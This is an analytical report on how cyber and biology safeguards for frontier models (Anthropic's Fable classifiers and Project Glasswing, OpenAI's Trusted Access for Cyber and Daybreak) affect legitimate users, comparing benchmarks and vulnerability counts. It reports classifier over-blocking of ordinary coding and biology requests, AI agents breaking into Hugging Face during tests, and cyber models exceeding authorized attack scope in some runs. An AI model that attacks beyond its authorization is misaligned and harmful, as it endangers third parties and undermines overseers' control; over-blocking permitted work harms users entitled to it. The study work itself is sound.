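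July 1 is the best of the four dates for studying a classifier, because the underlying model stayed the same. It is also the only date with outside tests available from both before and after the change.

The first result to attract attention was a fall in Fable 5's debugging score on the BridgeBench benchmark, from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton (2026), in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card*, explains why this figure is misleading. Only three of the 12 tasks reached Fable, and the benchmark scored every rerouted task as zero. Three perfect scores and nine zeros would average 25, so the zeros account for practically the whole fall. The lower score reflects what a developer without a fallback would experience. Someone using Anthropic's apps would have received answers to the rerouted tasks from Opus 4.8, and some of those answers would presumably have been correct.

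Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, produced more informative results. Its APEX-SWE benchmark consists of software engineering tasks such as building and connecting systems. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that in June, Fable 5 solved 65.5% of these tasks at the first attempt and Opus 4.8 solved 45.3%. After Fable 5 returned, it solved 54.8%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that scores on professional-services tasks were essentially unchanged.

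This comparison is close to a difference-in-differences. Coding scores fell by 10.7 points while professional-services scores barely changed, so the estimated effect of the new classifier on coding is a loss of about 11 points. The stable professional-services scores make it less likely that the whole service had got worse or that Mercor had changed its setup.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Mercor gives a margin of 6.2 points for the June score. If that is a 95% interval and the July score is about as uncertain, the margin for the change is:

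√(6.2² + 6.2²) ≈ 8.8 points

The true loss could then be from about 2 to 20 points. Using the same tasks both times would narrow this range. Mercor also ran its June test before the launch, so the safeguards may have differed from those the public got.

Mercor's scores also allow a rough estimate of how often the new classifier changed the outcome. Opus 4.8 scored 20.2 points lower than Fable in June. If the additional blocked tasks were typical and Opus 4.8 did all of them, they would make up 10.7 ÷ 20.2, or about 53%, of all tasks. The scores are uncertain enough that the real share could be anywhere from a tenth to nearly all. Even a tenth would be a heavy burden for software engineers, whose ordinary work the classifier was not meant to stop.

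Users' complaints fit the coding result but are less reliable. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users said Fable had got worse after its return, with coding more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. But Anthropic's account of the July change mentions only a cyber classifier, and Fable had blocked almost all biology queries since its launch. Some users may have missed the biology restriction during the three days in June and noticed it only in July.

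Subscription limits would also confound a study of what people got done in July. Anthropic included Fable in subscriptions for up to half of the weekly usage limit through July 7, and planned to charge separately after that. It later extended subscribers' access to July 12. Someone with a limited allowance may finish fewer tasks, or save Fable for the hardest ones, whatever the classifier does. Researchers could avoid this problem by studying developers who paid by the token throughout, since the limits applied to subscription plans.

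The announced dates may also miss some changes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, points out that any score taken with the classifiers on can become outdated, because Anthropic can retune them at any time. An unannounced adjustment in mid-July would look like a change in the users.

### The biology update of August

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what its biology classifier should block, and described harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. The new version went live on August 6, and the announcement is dated August 7. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

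The update most helped clinicians and people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. The update therefore mainly narrowed the safety margin and did little for the professional biologists who would seek verified access. The 85% figure is almost no help in estimating how much of these biologists' loss the company had removed.

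Because of this uneven effect, virologists could be a better comparison group for clinicians than coders are. Both professions work in biology, and both now had Opus 5 as the fallback, but the additional requests that the new classifier let through were mostly clinicians'. If clinicians' output rose in August and virologists' did not, the classifier would be a more likely cause than the better fallback model. The two professions would still need to have had similar trends beforehand, and many people are away in August.

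No outside group appears to have tested the biology classifier both before and after August 6. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* covers the update and mentions users whose harmless requests had triggered the safeguards, sometimes stopping a session partway through. Such reports are evidence that false positives happened, but not of how common they were before or after the update.

### Fable 5.1 and the cyber safeguards of September

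Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, should have seen about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1, according to the software blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). Legitimate users probably did benefit, but the model's release date is the hardest to use as a natural experiment because so much else changed at the same time.

Part of the reduction comes from a rule change: Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 had blocked. Blocking fewer kinds of requests reduces interventions even if the classifier is as error-prone as before. This helps legitimate users, as better accuracy does, but it doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from risky ones.

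The meaning of the 60% figure also depends on its baseline. In the system card, Anthropic compares Fable 5.1's false positives with those of Fable 5 at launch, before the stricter July classifier. If the 60% figure uses July or August as its baseline, some of the improvement only reverses the July change. For example, if there were 10 interventions per 100 sessions in June, 20 in July and 8 in September, the September rate would be 60% below July's but only 20% below June's. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the only overall rate Anthropic published at launch, which was under 5% of sessions for all safeguards combined.

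On the same day, Anthropic cut by 75% the charge for reusing material the model had already processed, but left the basic price per token unchanged. Anthropic estimates in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) that typical workloads billed by the token cost 25% less as a result. Customers who pay less may give the model more work, which would raise their weekly output even if the safeguards had not changed.

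The new model complicates a before-and-after comparison even more. Fable's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 42.0% to 55.8% between versions 5 and 5.1. The gentler September safeguards played no part in this rise, because Fable 5.1 was tested under earlier, less precise ones, according to an Anthropic footnote quoted by paddo. Customers, however, got the new model and the gentler safeguards on the same day, so their output would reflect both.

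A study of real users could use biologists as the comparison group in September. They got the new model and the lower prices, but Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists an 85% cut in biology interventions alongside the 60% figure, but the 85% most likely refers to the August update.) Subtracting the biologists' change from the coders' would remove the effect of the model and the prices if these had helped both groups equally. That is doubtful, since some of Fable 5.1's largest gains were in command-line engineering work.

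### Fewer blocks and more finished work

Both headline figures, 85% and 60%, count interventions. Fewer blocks are welcome, but they are not the same as more useful work.

In the earlier invented example, 85 of the 100 blocked biology requests were harmless. Suppose a user loses one minute on each of these, because Opus 5 answers a question about a blood test nearly as well as Fable, and a researcher loses two hours on each of the other 15. Together they lose 85 + 15 × 120 = 1,885 minutes. Unblocking the 85 harmless requests would reduce the number of blocks by 85% but the lost time by only 4.5%.

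Conversely, a single false positive early in a long coding job may switch the whole job to a weaker model, so removing that one block could save days.

Changes in who uses the model can also distort the results. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If the people the safeguards hurt most stop using Fable, average output among the remaining users can rise even though nobody gets more done. When the safeguards loosen and some of those people return with difficult requests, blocks may become more frequent even as users finish more useful work. Researchers can limit this problem by fixing the list of users before the event and continuing to count the work of those who leave, including work they do with other tools.

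## Project Glasswing: security findings without a comparison group

The published figures on Fable's safeguards are mostly counts of blocks. The largest published counts of finished work come from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, two months before Anthropic released Fable, its members began using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. But nobody has published matching counts for similar organizations that had only the public models, so it is hard to tell from Glasswing how much those models' safeguards hold security teams back.

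### Members and their work

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7 with about 50 organizations. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes that Anthropic did not name the new members or their countries.

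Anthropic picked organizations by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Self-selection is therefore probably less of a problem here than in programs where users apply because safeguards block their work. But members' results are a poor guide to what a freelance tester or a small company would gain from the same model.

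Members scanned their own code, shared methods with one another and worked with outside firms to check the model's findings. Many also use the model to write patches and check new code before release.

### The published counts

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that members found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in about a month. The network company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gives no denominator for the 10,000, such as how much code members scanned or how many reports they rejected.

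Anthropic also ran its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, and for this it does give denominators:

| Open-source scan, May 2026 | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 | – |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 | 27% of the 23,019 |
| High or critical ratings that people had checked | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 | 90.6% of the 1,752 |
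| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of the 1,752 |

The 90.6% covers only the 1,752 findings that people had checked, so applying it to all 23,019 would be a mistake. Anthropic applies the 62.4% to all 6,202 and expects nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws. That estimate is reasonable if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, but the reviewers may have started with the most convincing reports.

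By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had raised the number of possible flaws on its disclosure dashboard to 37,966. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real. These newer figures include findings by other Claude models. The 6,009 also include flaws that someone had already reported or that the project's maintainers don't plan to fix.

Anthropic ran this scan itself, so the scan shows what the company can do with its own models and budget, not what resulted from giving outsiders access.

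### What members' results are compared with

Several members told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. This figure compares each member with its own past, and much else changed in April besides the model. Members could draw on up to $100 million in free usage credits, and some adopted several new models at once. Palo Alto Networks, for example, used Mythos alongside Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) adds that results may depend on how well people direct the models and check their output, so a member that put its best engineers on the project could have improved for that reason too.

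Discovery was also rising outside the program. Security professionals track known vulnerabilities in a public catalog called CVE. Garrity found that GitHub, which issues CVE records for many open-source projects, had issued 476% more of them in the year to date. According to GitHub, no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and belongs to Glasswing, was up 157%. The two figures aren't comparable, because Mozilla groups many bugs under one record and Anthropic scanned open-source projects too. Subtracting GitHub's rise from Mozilla's in a difference-in-differences analysis therefore wouldn't show that access had slowed discovery.

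The program's expansion offers a better comparison. Anthropic chose the 150 later members for reasons similar to those for the original members, but the later group had no access from April 7 to June 2. Researchers could compare how many flaws the two groups found and fixed during those eight weeks, after checking that their earlier trends were similar. They would need the unpublished member list and confidential data on flaws, and they would have to account for the different industries in the second group. The comparison would estimate the value of the whole package, including the stronger model, the free credits and Anthropic's help.

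### Firefox 148 and Firefox 150

The most widely cited comparison comes from Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, while Firefox 148 had fixed 22 found with Claude Opus 4.6. That is about 12 times as many, but the two searches differed in nearly every respect:

| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Early Mythos Preview |
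| Who searched | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's own team |
| Method | Two weeks on nearly 6,000 files, starting with the JavaScript engine | An automated pipeline with many searches running in parallel |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| High severity | 14 | 180 |

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the first search in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the second, for which the team had built its own harness, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and lets it test its guesses by running code. Mozilla credits both the stronger models and its better techniques for the improvement. Even with Opus 4.6, the new harness found what Mozilla calls an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities, though Mozilla doesn't say how many.

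The better harness and extra effort make Mythos Preview look stronger than it was. But Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, which were probably among the easier ones, and this makes Mythos Preview look weaker.

Mozilla's figures for April allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because Mythos Preview and the other models used the same pipeline. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month. Besides the 271 from Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41, and the remaining 111 split roughly into thirds: Mythos Preview findings fixed in other releases, findings by other models, and findings by other methods. That gives Mythos Preview about 308 (271 + 37) and the other models about 37, a ratio of roughly eight to one. But Mozilla doesn't report how long each model searched, and if it gave the new model most of its computing power, the ratio would be high for that reason alone.

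A proper test would run both models through the same harness, on the same version of Firefox, with the same budget. It would be fairly easy to set up, since Mozilla describes swapping models in its finished pipeline as trivial.

Even that test would measure the difference between two models, not the effect of safeguards. According to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Mythos has fewer guardrails than earlier models, so members got greater ability and looser restrictions together. The public had no safeguarded version of Mythos Preview for comparison, though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 later made such a comparison possible. Safeguards probably didn't keep the Firefox 148 count low, either. Anthropic's researchers had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn the flaws into exploits. It succeeded with two of them, which Ben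 Asher and colleagues treat as a limit of the model's ability.

### The dispute over the counts

Eight days after the launch, VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, searched the CVE catalog for Glasswing's results. It found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic and 40 that credited its researchers or their collaborators. Only one, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, was explicitly tied to Glasswing. Thirty of the 40 had appeared before the launch, including 28 for Firefox.

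Searching CVE records for Anthropic's name was a useful check on the early publicity, but it will miss most of what members find in their own products. Mozilla placed its internally found bugs for Firefox 150, including those from Mythos Preview, under three CVE records covering 316 bugs. Some browser makers create no CVE record for flaws they find themselves.

Finders also wait before publishing a flaw so that users can update first. The convention is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. A search after eight days could hardly have found much.

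In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but still objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger with a hash (a short code computed from a text) of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, anyone can check it against the earlier hash to confirm that nobody has rewritten it, but this doesn't show that the flaw was serious or even real.

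About five months into the program, Garrity compared the ledger with the dashboard in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger listed 202. The ledger also contained 245 withdrawn entries, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's report that a high share of findings were real flaws. But the withdrawals are weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits the finding and gives it a new hash (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

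Garrity's figures on severity are more convincing. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms' figure of 62.4% in May also suggests that Claude overstates severity. Any count of high or critical flaws based on Claude's ratings is therefore probably too high.

The delay in disclosure also explains less as time passes. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws reported to open-source projects and 97 patched as of May 22. By November 2, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches, so the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%. The 90 days had run out in August for everything reported by May 22. Yet even if all 629 patches had been for the first 1,596 flaws, about 60% of those flaws would still have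 had no known patch. Some of the gap comes from maintainers' unannounced fixes and from duplicate reports, but much of the rest is probably a real backlog.

### Whether weaker models could have found the same flaws

The security firm Aisle, which builds a competing system for finding flaws, tried to show that a team without Mythos Preview could manage with much weaker models. Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how the firm took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them with downloadable weights. All eight recognized the FreeBSD flaw, but only one worked out the full chain of errors behind a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

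Critics in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* replied that isolating the relevant code beforehand removes the hardest part of the job, finding a few bad lines among millions. Fort accepts that the test does not show small models finding flaws from start to finish, but argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search.

In a follow-up test by Aisle, six models each examined the FreeBSD function three times with the flaw and three times after the fix. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code.

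Suppose a team scans 10,000 functions, 10 of which have flaws. A model that catches every flaw but flags two thirds of the safe functions will produce 10 real reports and 6,660 false ones. Most safe code looks less suspicious than a freshly fixed function, so the actual false alarm rate is probably lower. But even at 5%, the team would have to sort through about 500 false reports to find the 10 real ones.

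Another replication is closer to standard users' situation. Aspen Digital reports that Niels Provos reproduced findings from models like Mythos with a harness around Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which anyone could use. Reproducing a known flaw is easier than finding a new one, at least for someone who knows where to look.

The data-transfer tool curl is an example of what Mythos Preview can add after other tools, since its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so most software probably has more vulnerabilities left to find.

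Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated finding flaws from exploiting them. On about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Its results on finding flaws were less clear. High- and critical-severity CVE records at 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also risen, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in discovery are fewer false positives and better judgment about which flaws matter. Garrity's finding that Claude rates severity too high is consistent with an improvement in that judgment.

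This matches the scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, where users of the fallback lost little performance when reproducing known flaws but nearly all of it when writing exploits. Glasswing's headline figures count flaws found, and finding flaws is the work in which public models come closest to Mythos. Counts of working exploits would be more useful for estimating how much safeguards hinder penetration testers, but Anthropic's May update gives none for members.

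### Spillover from members to everyone else

When Mozilla fixes a flaw, everyone who updates Firefox is safer, whether or not they have access to Mythos. Anthropic says that such fixes by the project's first members reduce the risk for billions of people. Statisticians call this spillover, meaning that treating one group also changes the other group's results.

Security outcomes are a misleading measure of the value of access because members' fixes to shared software also protect nonmembers. Suppose two banks each start with 100 exploitable flaws, 80 in software that both use and 20 in their own code. One bank joins Glasswing and fixes 10 of the flaws in its own code, while other members fix 40 in the shared software.

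| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member bank | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Other bank | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The program removed 50 flaws from the member bank and 40 from the other, so comparing the two banks shows a difference of only 10 and leaves out most of the benefit. If both banks used only shared software, they would be equally secure and access would seem worthless.

Methods also spread to standard users. Anthropic offers qualifying customers the harness and instructions that it and Glasswing members developed with Mythos Preview, for use with public models. Cisco, a member, has published the specification for its own evaluation system. These methods should help standard users find more flaws, narrowing the gap with members in findings as well as in security.

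Some spillover is harmful. Maintainers who handle a large number of reports from Anthropic have less time for reports from others. A published patch can also help attackers find the flaw in unpatched systems.

Researchers could better estimate how much safeguards hinder legitimate users by measuring the work itself, such as the hours a team needs to confirm a flaw in its own code. A colleague at another company may still have influenced the team's methods, but fixes to shared software won't hide the difference between teams with and without access.

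### The limits of faster discovery

Anthropic acknowledged in May that the human work of checking, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the bottleneck. Of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to open-source projects, 75 had a patch. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

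The number of flaws a team fixes each week is the smaller of two numbers:

fixed = min(flaws confirmed, flaws the team has time to fix)

A tenfold rise in findings may not lead to more fixes. Suppose a team has time to fix 20 flaws a week. Whether it confirms 30 with a public model or 300 with Mythos, it fixes 20. Access to Mythos still helps if the longer list contains worse flaws and the team can tell which they are, or if the model shortens the work of checking and patching.

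Organizations with enough staff can gain much more from the same model than a volunteer who maintains an open-source project alone. Mozilla usually fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, with over 100 people contributing code.

Differences of this kind can even make the safeguarded model look better. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The open-source scan with Mythos Preview had led to 97 known patches by then. Anthropic says this is largely because companies were fixing their own software, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

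## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

Glasswing's members got a stronger model and looser restrictions at the same time. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber partly separates these changes. Most members use the same model as the public but with fewer safeguards, while a smaller group gets a separate model trained for security work. OpenAI also admits most members by rule instead of picking them one by one, so the program is much larger than Glasswing.

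### From a pilot to Daybreak

At the launch in February, individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer blocks, and OpenAI invited teams that needed more access to apply for a separate tier. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Since August, the tiers have been part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider security program.

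| Date in 2026 | Standard model with fewer safeguards | Separate security model |
|---|---|---|
| February 5 | For individuals who pass the identity check | For invited teams and researchers |
| April 14 | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers |
| May 7 | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure |
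| June 22 | – | Improved GPT-5.5-Cyber, for about 30 partners |
| August 10 | Daybreak Blue, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Astra for more Blue members | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected Red members |

CyberMaterial gives the number of partners in June, and Riley (2026) describes the November changes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the general public in September, but Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that not everyone got all of its security abilities. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced ones to a group of testers first and to Blue members later.

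### Two kinds of treatment

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same requests at different levels of access. One request is for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Standard users of GPT-5.5 got either a safety notice or a safer alternative, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When then asked to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, while GPT-5.5-Cyber complied. OpenAI chose these examples, so they indicate where the limits are but not how often people run into them.

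The lower tier allows a nearly clean comparison because its members use the same underlying model as the public. OpenAI describes the difference as fewer refusals caused by classifiers. The React example suggests that a little more may change, since the standard version sometimes wrote the refusal itself, without a safety notice. Trusted access may also affect the instructions the model receives.

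Users in the upper tier get a different model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and also to analyze compiled programs without their source code. If a malware analyst gets more done with it than with the standard model, the gain could come from fewer refusals, greater skill at the work, or both.

The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was the best opportunity to separate these two explanations. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. For about six weeks, two models of roughly equal skill differed mostly in what they would refuse. That period ended in June, when OpenAI released an improved version that reproduced 85.6% of the known flaws in CyberGym. The score it was compared with was 81.8%, which CyberMaterial attributes to the preview and Blockchain News to the standard GPT-5.5. One outlet may have mislabeled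 that score, but if both are right, the preview and the standard model scored the same on this test.

### How many requests each version completes

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) has the most useful figures on the program. OpenAI sent each version a set of requests about advanced security work, such as chaining exploits or getting around a login, and counted how many it completed.

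| Model and access | What differs from the public version | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | – | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | No system-level safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Older model, trained to refuse less | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Built on Sol, trained to refuse less and to exploit flaws better | 95.0% |

The system-level safeguards screen requests from outside the model. Removing them raised the completion rate by only half a point, and the other 93 points came with the retrained model. This small increase doesn't show that the outer safeguards block little, because a request that both they and the model's trained refusals would stop gets through only when both are removed. Sol refuses about 98 of every 100 such requests on its own, so removing the outer safeguards can let through at most two more. If OpenAI had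 instead retrained the model first and kept the outer safeguards, the rate might have stayed near zero, and the safeguards would have looked responsible for nearly the whole loss. Running GPT-5.6-Cyber behind the public's safeguards would show how much they block.

The half point also doesn't measure the value of Blue, because OpenAI built this test around the work that Red is for. Blue members mostly review code, analyze malware and respond to incidents, and OpenAI did not publish completion rates for those tasks.

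Not all of the 93 points represent help that legitimate users should have received. One request was for a tool that bypasses the Mac's password prompts and decrypts a browser's cookies, which a thief would want at least as much as a security tester would. The test also measures only whether a model answers and doesn't check whether its exploit works.

In its announcements of the program from February to August, OpenAI did not report how often the safeguards block ordinary customers, so the rate is unknown. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, but it gives no figures.

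An incident in July shows how blocks can hinder defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal tests. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that responders had been unable to use frontier models, a gap that Blue now fills. Delays during a break-in are probably far more harmful than the same delays in a routine code review. But the incident is also evidence for safeguards. The agents were running in test environments, and OpenAI believes from later testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

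### Whether the Cyber models are more skilled

If the Cyber models were only more permissive, nearly all of a member's gain would come from permission. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6-Cyber suggest that this is partly true. It beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in a benchmark called ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. But it did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI puts down to shorter reports. On ExploitBench, the test of full exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with Blue access did best under the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap narrowed at 600. (Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Cyber model won on every task, which OpenAI's own account contradicts.)

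OpenAI ran every model at its highest public reasoning setting, where GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason for longer and use more tokens. Some of its lead on the tests it won may therefore come from extra computation, which a Blue member could partly match by rerunning Sol.

On ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access develops browser exploits better than the Cyber model, yet it completes only 2% of requests about exploit chains and similar work. The difference is probably due to context, because the benchmark places the model in a closed test environment with a target that is obviously there to be attacked, while a bare request for attack code could come from anyone. Sol might complete far more than 2% of these requests for a professional who sets up a similar environment, so the completion rates probably exaggerate what Blue members lose by not having Red.

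The figures for GPT-6 Cyber are more dramatic but less informative, because they compare it with a model from the previous generation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research software. A better comparison would be with GPT-6 Astra, the model on which OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber.

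Astra is more capable than Sol, which could explain much of that gap. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested both models on real software with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14% and 17%. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, and Sol never did. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. If Irregular is right, a Red member who moves from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber mostly gains permission to do more with the model, and gains little capability outside those long tasks.

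The Institute ran its tests with the models' security safeguards disabled. Repeating them with the safeguards on would directly measure what standard users lose on such a task, using the same weights and an independent tester. In April, OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test the model's abilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). The Institute's 95-task evaluation of GPT-5.5, described by crypto.news, covered the standard model.

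Scores from different announcements should not be compared to measure progress. Blockchain News reported in June that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, and Bot Mutiny reported in November that its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored 32.1%. Yet OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber on this benchmark. By then the company was using a new version of the test, which probably explains the lower score.

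After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the systems that a researcher has authorized. In a test that placed easily hacked services around the real target, GPT-6 Cyber went outside the authorized scope in 0.07% of runs and GPT-5.6-Cyber in 5.51%, according to Riley. A tester who trusts the agent more can let it run unattended for longer, which would raise output for a reason unrelated to refusals.

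### Credits, support and the missing comparison

Members can also get benefits unrelated to the model. API credits, for example, let a team run more searches and so find more flaws with any model. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits at the launch, and the first recipients included the security firms Trail of Bits and Semgrep. The later offer in OpenAI's *Daybreak* includes $1 billion in credits, a tool that finds and patches flaws, and a network of partner companies.

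Several companies on OpenAI's partner list, including Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and Palo Alto Networks, also belong to Project Glasswing, so a rise in their findings since April could come from either program. SpecterOps, another partner, told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved in weeks of intermittent effort. That is a large gain, but the comparison is with older models, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

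To isolate permission, researchers would have to hold the person, the weights and the support constant and change only what the system refuses:

| Comparison | Same person | Same weights | Same support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard user of Sol and a Blue member | No | Yes | Often not |
| One tester before and after joining Blue | Yes | Yes, unless OpenAI updates the model | Often not |
| One tester moving from Blue to Red | Yes | No | Often not |
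| One Blue member, with the outer safeguards on for a random half of tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row isolates the effect of permission. The tester would do each task once, with the safeguards either on or off, and researchers would compare the average results. OpenAI could run this test with volunteers, who would be somewhat inconvenienced for a few weeks.

The design works only for safeguards outside the model. Trained refusals are part of the weights, so the closest substitute is a variant that OpenAI has trained to refuse less but otherwise left unchanged, as it largely did with the May preview. Researchers would also have to record the exact model they used. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* documentation lists a name that always points to the latest Cyber model, so the model can change during a study without any action by a team using that name.

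### The case for broad admission

OpenAI argues that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants access to depend on clear criteria, such as identity checks, that computers can increasingly apply, so that small organizations have the same chance of getting it as large ones. It also argues that waiting for a manual review puts defenders at a disadvantage, because existing models can already find vulnerabilities and attackers are experimenting with these models.

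Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic took the opposite view in April, judging Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely. The disagreement is partly about how much harm a single wrongly admitted user could do. Admitting a few such users is tolerable if the model adds little to what attackers already have, but it may not be if the model lets one person do what used to take a skilled team.

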